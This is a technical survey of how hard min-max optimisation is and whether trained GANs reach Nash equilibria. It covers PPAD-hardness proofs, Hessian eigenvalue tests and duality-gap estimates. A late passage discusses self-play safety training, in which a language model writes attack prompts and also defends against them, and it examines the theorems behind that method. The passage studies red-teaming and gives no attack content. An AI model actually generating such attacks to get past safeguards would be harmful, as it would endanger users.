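PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, although the proof that one exists gives no quick way to find it. In its model problem, End-of-the-Line, a graph has 2ᴺ nodes, each with at most one arrow coming in and at most one going out, so the graph consists of separate paths and loops. A short program computes any node's neighbours. Given one end of a path, the task is to find any other end. One must exist because the path has to stop somewhere, but following the arrows can take exponentially many steps.

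A problem is PPAD-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in the class PPAD, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a finite two-player game whose payoffs need not sum to zero is PPAD-complete. Most researchers believe that PPAD-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, but nobody has proved it.

Minimising a single function is easier because its value measures progress. Each gradient step lowers the function by at least a fixed amount until the slope is small, so if the function stays between −B and B, gradient descent finds an approximate local minimum in a number of steps proportional to BL/ε. A game has no single quantity that falls with every step, so training can cycle.

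### Hardness with coupled constraints

Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding an (ε, δ)-local equilibrium in the middle range is PPAD-complete for games with smooth payoffs and coupled constraints, as in the earlier example that allowed only pairs with x ≥ y. Unless every PPAD problem can be solved in polynomial time, no method can find such an equilibrium in all of these games in time polynomial in the number of coordinates d and in 1/ε. They also proved, without this assumption, that a method that can only query the payoff and its gradient needs a number of queries exponential in at least one of d, 1/ε, L and G.

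Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints*, found a much simpler proof, which shows what the coupling does. Their payoff is essentially

f(x, y) = F(x)·(x − y), with F(x) = Mx + c,

and the constraints keep x and y almost equal. The slope in y is −F(x), and the slope in x is F(x) plus a term that is small when x ≈ y. So x going down its slope and y going up its slope both move along −F. If neither can move, the players have found a point z of the unit cube at which F(z)·(z′ − z) ≥ 0, up to a small error, for every z′ in the cube. That problem is PPAD-hard, even though F is linear.

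This payoff is quadratic in x and linear in y. When the players' constraints are separate, approximate first-order points of any smooth payoff that is concave in y can be found in time polynomial in d and 1/ε. The difficulty here therefore comes from the coupled constraints, which ordinary GANs and adversarial training do not have. If each player's constraint can depend on the other's choice, the problem is PPAD-hard even for payoffs linear in each player's strategy. The proof uses a constraint that forces y to copy x.

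*The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games*, by Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2025), proves a hardness result for symmetric solutions, those with x = y, without coupled constraints. When f(x, y) = −f(y, x), a symmetric first-order point always exists, but finding one approximately is PPAD-complete even for quadratic payoffs. If both players follow the same algorithm and so always hold the same strategy, they can only converge to a symmetric point. Many standard training rules must therefore converge slowly or not at all in some of these games, again unless PPAD problems can be solved in polynomial time.

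### Hardness with separate constraints

*The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, February 2026) removed both restrictions. It proves that finding any approximate first-order point is PPAD-hard even when the payoff is smooth and each player freely chooses d numbers between 0 and 1. A zero-sum payoff cannot make the players imitate each other, because whatever draws one towards its opponent drives the opponent away. The payoff in the proof therefore encodes two hard problems. At every approximate first-order point, either the distances between the players' choices encode a solution to a PPAD-hard circuit problem, or x and y nearly coincide somewhere and give a solution to the problem with F above. Unless PPAD problems can be solved in polynomial time, no general method can find such a point in time polynomial in d and 1/ε.

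The proof assumes that the algorithm can inspect the program that computes the payoff. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, published in May, covers algorithms that receive only values and gradients at points they choose. On the same cubes, these algorithms need a number of queries exponential in a power of d, even when 1/ε is only polynomial in d. The bound requires no assumption about PPAD and holds even if the algorithm has unlimited computation between queries.

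These payoffs were elaborate, but the problem is also PPAD-hard for quadratic payoffs on the cube, as Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues proved in June 2026 in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*. It remains hard even when the payoff is a sum of single variables and products of two different variables, with each variable in at most three terms.

For a quadratic payoff, v′ is constant, and without limits on the strategies, v = 0 is a system of linear equations. The only hard part is working out which coordinates end up at 0 or 1. The hard payoffs also have few interior equilibria. If no variable is squared, f_xx has zeros on its diagonal, so it has a negative eigenvalue unless it is entirely zero. When it has one, the player choosing x can gain by moving away from any stationary point inside the cube, so a local Nash equilibrium can exist only on the boundary.

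In October, Kalavasis and colleagues studied the game in which each player chooses one number in [0, 1]. They showed that finding ε-approximate first-order points of a smooth payoff is hard for CLS when ε may be exponentially small. CLS is the part of PPAD that also contains the search for stationary points by gradient descent. They also proved that any deterministic method restricted to payoff and gradient queries needs at least on the order of 1/√ε queries, or about a thousand for ε = 10⁻⁶. A single player minimising over [0, 1] needs only about twenty, by repeatedly halving an interval on which the slope changes sign. For two players, no deterministic query method can therefore succeed with a number of queries that grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, and an algorithm whose running time grows that slowly is unlikely even if it can read the payoff's program.

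All the 2026 results concern first-order points, and every local Nash equilibrium is one. No method can find a local equilibrium in every game, because some games have none, so the results are not needed to rule out such a method, though it would contradict them. They do not directly show how hard it is to find a local equilibrium in a game known to have one.

### Payoffs with enough structure

The hardness results apply to the worst case over a broad class of payoffs, and extra assumptions can exclude the hard ones. For example, gradient methods reach global equilibria under the two-player Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition and for the very wide two-layer networks described earlier.

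Lu and Wang (2025), in *A first-order method for nonconvex—nonconcave minimax problems*, require a similar inequality only where y is close to its best reply. The region where it must hold may shrink as x approaches a solution. In their example, x lies in [1, 2], y lies in [−1, 1], and the payoff is

−(1 − y²)² + x(1 − y²)³ + ½(x − 1)² − x.

For x > 1 the best reply is y = 0, but the slope in y is also zero at y = 1, a worse choice. A condition imposed on all y would therefore fail there, although the local condition holds. For this kind of example, the method finds approximate stationary points of φ, the payoff after y's best reply, using a number of gradient evaluations that grows roughly as 1/ε². It therefore solves the game in which x moves first, and it must start from a y that is already close to the best reply.

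*Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex—Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods* (Dong, Yao and Zhang, 2026) gives a method that does not need such a start. The method adds to the payoff a penalty that is zero exactly when ∇y f = 0, then minimises the sum over both x and y by gradient descent, so the sum falls at every step. It finds an approximate first-order point in roughly 1/ε² gradient evaluations. The main assumptions are that the points where the penalised payoff is low lie in a bounded region and, in the simplest version, that f_yy is invertible wherever ∇y f = 0 in that region. ReLU discriminators violate the second assumption because their rescaling symmetry makes f_yy singular. The constrained version requires y to lie in a set with a smoothly curved boundary, such as a ball, so it does not cover the cubes used in the hardness proofs.

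The method does not care whether y is at a maximum. Near the origin, the payoff in the paper's own example is

10x² + 23(cos x − 1) + (x − y)².

When started nearby, gradient descent on the penalised payoff converges to a point with x = y ≈ 0.90 or to its mirror image. Both gradients are zero there, but f_yy is 2, so the maximising player would gain by moving slightly in either direction.

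## What has been measured in trained networks

The hardness results describe worst cases, so they do not show what kind of point an ordinary training run reaches. Researchers have studied this by training networks and computing derivatives at the final weights.

### Testing a point

The first step is to check that the norm of v is close to zero. Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019) explain in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks* that the norm has to cover both players, because one player's gradient can be almost zero while the other's is not.

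The second step is to look for curvature of the wrong sign in each player's own Hessian. For a million weights, this matrix has a trillion entries, too many to store, but a program can multiply it by any vector u without storing it. The program computes the player's gradient g, then differentiates the dot product g·u with respect to the weights, which gives the Hessian times u. Standard eigenvalue routines need only these products. The simplest routine repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the matrix until the component for the eigenvalue of largest magnitude outgrows the rest.

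The same method also gives the eigenvalues of v′, which show whether the point is stable but not whether it is an equilibrium.

A stationary point is not a local Nash equilibrium if either player's own cost curves downward in any direction. Finding only positive values in a partial list of eigenvalues doesn't prove that the point is an equilibrium, because the list may omit a negative one. For example, if a Hessian has the eigenvalues 50, 49, ..., 1 and −0.5, the twenty largest in magnitude are all positive. Searching directly for the lowest eigenvalue is better. Subtracting 50 times the identity matrix turns the −0.5 into −50.5, which is then the largest in magnitude. Even a complete list doesn't settle whether the point is a local Nash equilibrium if the lowest eigenvalue is zero, as it usually is in networks with rescaling symmetries.

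### Generators that stop at a saddle

Berard and colleagues trained GANs with the non-saturating loss, the usual choice in practice, in which the generator maximises log D. They also used the Wasserstein loss with a gradient penalty, which penalises the discriminator when the norm of its gradient differs from 1. Neither game is zero-sum. In the second, the penalty appears only in the discriminator's loss, although it also depends on the generator's samples. The right test is therefore on the Hessian of each player's own loss with respect to that player's parameters.

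Berard and colleagues' simplest dataset was 10,000 numbers from a mixture of two bell curves, centred at 2 and −2, and each network had one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units. They used larger convolutional networks for the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. Plain gradient steps did not converge on the mixture, so they used the extragradient method for 30,000 steps on the full dataset. This method takes a trial step, computes v there, and uses that v to step from the original point, which damps rotation. On the images they used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, and Adam with extragradient steps. They tested the weights that had produced the best samples during training.

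The norm of v was small at these end points. Most of the points appeared to be stable, although some eigenvalues of v′ had the wrong sign in a few runs. Berard and colleagues report that one such point performed about as well as a stable one. The evidence for stability is weaker than it looks because it, too, is based on only some of the eigenvalues. The eigenvalues had large imaginary parts, so training rotates around its end points in real networks, as expected from the toy examples.

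The generator's Hessian had clearly negative eigenvalues for both losses and all three datasets, so the generator was at a saddle of its own loss. The discriminator was also at a saddle with the non-saturating loss on CIFAR-10. None of these points was a local Nash equilibrium, yet the samples were good. Berard and colleagues concluded that a GAN may not need to reach an equilibrium to perform well, and questioned whether equilibria with good performance exist.

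Their explanation is that the discriminator's response turns the saddle. In their example the generator has two weights, g₁ and g₂, and the discriminator has one, d. The generator minimises

(g₂ − dg₁ − 1)² − ½(g₁ + dg₂ − 1)²,

and the discriminator minimises d(5g₁ + 4g₂ − 9). All gradients are zero at g₁ = g₂ = 1 and d = 0. With d fixed at 0, the generator's loss falls as g₁ moves away from 1 in either direction.

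If g₁ moves to 1.1, the generator's slope in g₁ becomes −0.1, so gradient descent pushes g₁ further from 1. But the discriminator's slope becomes 0.5, so d falls. Once d reaches −0.1, the generator's slope in g₁ is about +0.02, and gradient descent pushes g₁ back towards 1. The eigenvalues of v′ at the point are about −0.18 and −0.41 ± 3.27i, so training converges there. Berard and colleagues compare this to a ball on a saddle-shaped surface, which rolls off if the surface stands still but can stay near the centre if the surface spins fast enough.

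### Earlier spectra

In 2017, Mescheder and colleagues measured eigenvalues of v′ in networks trained on data from eight narrow clusters on a circle in the plane, each with standard deviation 0.01. The generator and the discriminator each had four hidden layers of 16 ReLU units. Plain training jumped between the clusters, while consensus optimisation converged smoothly to the data over 20,000 steps. At the end, most eigenvalues of v′ were very close to the imaginary axis. The eigenvalues of the adjusted field that consensus optimisation follows lay further to the left.

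*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* later attributed this result to the narrow clusters. When the data lie close to a lower-dimensional set, the discriminator's objective barely penalizes its slope in the directions that lead away from that set. The GAN then behaves much like the Dirac-GAN, whose eigenvalues are purely imaginary.

Mescheder and colleagues describe their end point as near a Nash equilibrium, but the eigenvalues of v′ cannot confirm this. A sign test on v′ would not settle the matter for most GANs either, because the non-saturating game is not zero-sum. Testing the players separately avoids both this problem and the question of how to attribute the eigenvalues of v′ to one player or the other, which *Scalable Nested Optimization for Deep Learning* (2024) calls open.

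The 2017 and 2019 experiments used networks that are small by current standards, and they do not show where larger or better regularised GANs end up.

### Sources of error

Training never makes v exactly zero, so a tested point can at best be close to an equilibrium. Suppose one player's Hessian has an eigenvalue −a at the tested point, and its eigenvalues change by at most ρ per unit of distance in the weights. Then its lowest eigenvalue stays negative within a distance of a/ρ, so no local Nash equilibrium lies that close. If a is 0.1 and ρ is 1,000, this excludes only points within 0.0001. For real networks ρ is unknown, so a negative eigenvalue rules out a nearby equilibrium only if it is large.

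A tiny negative eigenvalue may not matter in practice. In the earlier payoff x⁴ − tx² − y⁴ with t = 0.0001, the origin is not an equilibrium, but two equilibria lie only 0.007 away, and the minimising player lowers the payoff by just 2.5 billionths by moving to one of them.

On average, the squared norm of a mini-batch gradient exceeds that of the true gradient by the total variance of the estimate. This excess is inversely proportional to the batch size. For example, if the true gradient is zero and each of a million weights has a gradient that varies between examples with a standard deviation of 0.01, batches of 100 examples give a measured norm of about 1. Mescheder and colleagues credit Ferenc Huszár with pointing out this bias and suggest subtracting the estimated variance.

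Hessian estimates have a similar bias. The lowest eigenvalue of an average of matrices is at least the average of their lowest eigenvalues, so the lowest eigenvalue of a Hessian estimated from a small sample tends to be below the true one. An easy check is to find the direction w on one part of the data and compute wᵀHw on another part, which gives an unbiased estimate of the curvature along w.

ReLU units can hide curvature completely. Suppose a player controls x and its cost is the average of max(0, x − s) over 10,000 data points s spread evenly between 0 and 1. This average is almost exactly x²/2, which has second derivative 1. But it is a straight line between the kinks, so software that differentiates it twice returns 0. The software also returns 0 if the cost is negated, which makes it curve downward. In either case, evaluating the cost a short distance on both sides of x would reveal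 the curvature.

### Searching for a better strategy

Another way to test an equilibrium is to let each player look for a better strategy. The duality gap of a pair (x, y) is

max over y′ of f(x, y′) − min over x′ of f(x′, y).

The duality gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly at a global Nash equilibrium. *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs* (Grnarova, Levy and colleagues, 2018) proposes it for monitoring GAN training. The paper proves that, with networks of unlimited capacity, the gap is at least as large as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the real and generated distributions differ.

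Computing the exact gap is NP-hard, so it is estimated by copying the discriminator and training the copy for a fixed number of steps against the frozen generator, then doing the same with the roles reversed. Training the GAN, finding the stronger opponents and measuring the gap each use separate data. On mixtures of 8, 20 and 25 clusters in the plane, the estimate fell to zero when training converged to the data, and it was large or oscillating when the generator kept switching between clusters. When a generator trained on MNIST settled on a single digit, the estimate was steady but not zero.

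The search may miss the strongest opponent, so this estimate can be smaller than the true gap but, apart from sampling noise, not larger. A clearly positive value therefore proves that the pair is not a global equilibrium, but a value near zero doesn't prove that it is one. If the search stays close to the pair, the estimate also can't distinguish a local equilibrium from a global one.

Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues (2020), in *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training*, identified a worse failure, which occurs when the search starts exactly at a stationary point. The gradients there are zero, so the copies never move and the estimate is zero whether or not the point is an equilibrium. To avoid this, they shift the copies slightly at random before training them. At the origin of −x² + y², where each player's choice is the worst available, the original estimate is 0. If each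 copy instead starts 0.01 away and takes 20 steps of size 0.1, the estimate is about 0.29.

In *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap*, Sidheekh, Aimen and Krishnan (2021) applied both kinds of test to a GAN trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs. When they continued to train only the generator, its loss fell but its images got worse. The largest eigenvalues in magnitude of the generator's Hessian included both positive and negative values, which agrees with the earlier results of Berard and colleagues. Farnia and Ozdaglar had seen the same deterioration in images when the discriminator was frozen.

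Good GANs can fail the Nash test, so Sidheekh and colleagues changed the second term of the duality gap. Their version lets the discriminator respond to the generator's move but penalizes it for changing, as in a proximal equilibrium. They compared both gaps with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far generated images are from real ones, so lower is better. During training of a Wasserstein GAN on CIFAR-10, the FID had a correlation of 0.21 with the ordinary gap and 0.74 with the proximal gap.

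The larger the penalty λ on changing the discriminator can be before the proximal gap rises above zero, the closer the result is to a Nash equilibrium. On CIFAR-10 and a dataset of celebrity faces, the gap stayed near zero until λ reached about 10 and then rose sharply. On MNIST it stayed near zero until about 10,000, which suggests that the MNIST result was much closer to an equilibrium. At very small λ the gap mostly measures the generator. At λ = 0 the formula no longer depends on the current discriminator, so a perfect generator has a gap of zero with any discriminator. The gap's close agreement with image quality is therefore not in itself evidence of an equilibrium.

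### Recent GANs

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, combine a loss that compares each generated sample with a real one with penalties on the discriminator's slope. They prove that, with a penalty on either real or generated samples, training converges to an ideal solution if it starts close to one. In an ideal solution, the generator matches the data and the discriminator is constant. The theorem applies to network weights, but it assumes that an ideal solution exists and doesn't show that training gets close to it.

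In their own experiment on a dataset with 1,000 kinds of image, training diverged early when they penalised the slope only on real samples, although the theorem covers that case. When they also penalised it on generated samples, their generator produced all 1,000 kinds, while one trained with the classic loss and the same penalties produced 693. On faces at 256 × 256 pixels, their final model had an FID of 2.75, against 3.78 for the older StyleGAN2. These results measure only samples, so they don't show whether the generator is at a minimum of its own loss.

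Xia, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *UCD*, claim to measure the "extent of Nash equilibrium" in GANs that generate images by class. Their measure is how often the discriminator gives an image's true class one of its highest scores. In a strong GAN trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the true class was among the top 3 only 10% of the time and among the top 10 only 20%. They then removed the class label from the discriminator's input, trained the discriminator to predict the class, and added another training loss, which led to an FID of 1.47.

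However, the accuracy is not a test of equilibrium. The argument for it relies on the formula for an ideal discriminator, which gives a wrong class a score of zero wherever the generator can produce the image for that class, no matter how badly the generator matches the data. The accuracy also depends on the networks' outputs and does not test whether either player could gain by changing its weights.

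*Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) claims convergence to the "exact Nash equilibrium". The proof concerns a Dirac-GAN in which a third variable follows a running average of the generator's weight, and a penalty of strength α pulls the generator towards that average. Two of the three eigenvalues are purely imaginary without the penalty, but all three have negative real part for any α > 0. The result is correct, but it covers only three weights and guarantees convergence only for small enough steps. It doesn't transfer to the image networks.

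### Language models that play against themselves

Some researchers now train language models in competition and describe the target as a Nash equilibrium. In their theorems, a player's strategy is the set of probabilities that a model gives to its possible outputs. The average reward is linear in each player's probabilities when the other's are fixed, so the payoff is convex-concave and every local equilibrium is global. As with GANs, the payoff is no longer convex-concave as a function of the network's weights.

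Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, train one model both to write attack prompts and to respond to them. Their theorem states that if a reward model gives unsafe responses −1 and safe ones, including refusals, at least 0, then at a Nash equilibrium the defender responds safely to every prompt. If some prompt produced an unsafe response, the attacker could always send that prompt, and the defender would score −1. The defender could then do better by refusing everything, which contradicts the equilibrium.

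Both moves in this proof are large changes of strategy, and a local Nash equilibrium in the weights rules out gains only from small ones. The theorem therefore does not apply to a model that only passes a second-order test. The usual definition of a local equilibrium in the weights also does not apply, because the two roles share one set of weights and neither player can change its weights without changing the other's.

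Liu and colleagues state that the theorem does not guarantee convergence to an equilibrium. They also reward correct formatting and attacks that keep the original intent, which the zero-sum payoff leaves out. They interpret these rewards as limits on the allowed strategies and say the theorem still holds. But one of their limits forbids the defender from refusing harmless requests. This rules out the defender used in the proof, which refuses everything, so the proof would need another defender that is always safe and stays within the limits.

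In five models with 3 to 14 billion weights, training improved safety by up to 95% across 14 benchmarks. Testing for an equilibrium, however, would require freezing the defender and training new attackers against it until they stopped improving.

*MAGIC* (2026) points out that the theorem covers only the average reward for each prompt, so half the responses to a prompt could be unsafe if the other half earned the maximum reward of 1. In *MAGIC*'s sequential game, the defender sees the prompt before responding, and its own theorem covers every response the defender might give. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) objects to the zero-sum payoff, and also to the shared weights because sharing can lead the attacker to refuse to write attacks. It trains an attacker and a defender jointly in a non-zero-sum game. If the two have separate weights, one could in principle test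 each player's Hessian.

Other methods train a model to produce responses that people prefer to those of any rival model. The payoff is the probability that one response beats the other. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) proves that the duality gap of the average strategy shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds of training, provided that each round solves its optimisation problem and the preference model stabilises quickly enough. The average strategy picks one of the T trained models at random for each response. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) notes that deploying such a mixture takes enormous storage and computation, so a useful guarantee must cover the final model. A guarantee for the average may not extend to the final model. In the game with payoff xy, for example, players taking very small steps circle the origin, so their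 average position approaches the equilibrium but their current position never does.

*S-SPPO* (2026) reports that its training method preserves a game in which the two players' payoffs add up to a constant, and presents this as support for convergence to a Nash equilibrium. Its experimental evidence is a 52.19% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares models' responses. A win rate against one fixed opponent can't show that no other strategy would beat the model. There are also theoretical reasons for caution about simple methods of this kind. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a standard iterative method can perform exponentially worse as the penalty for moving away from a reference model gets weaker, because the method explores too little. The paper proposes a version that explores deliberately, which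 removes this exponential dependence.
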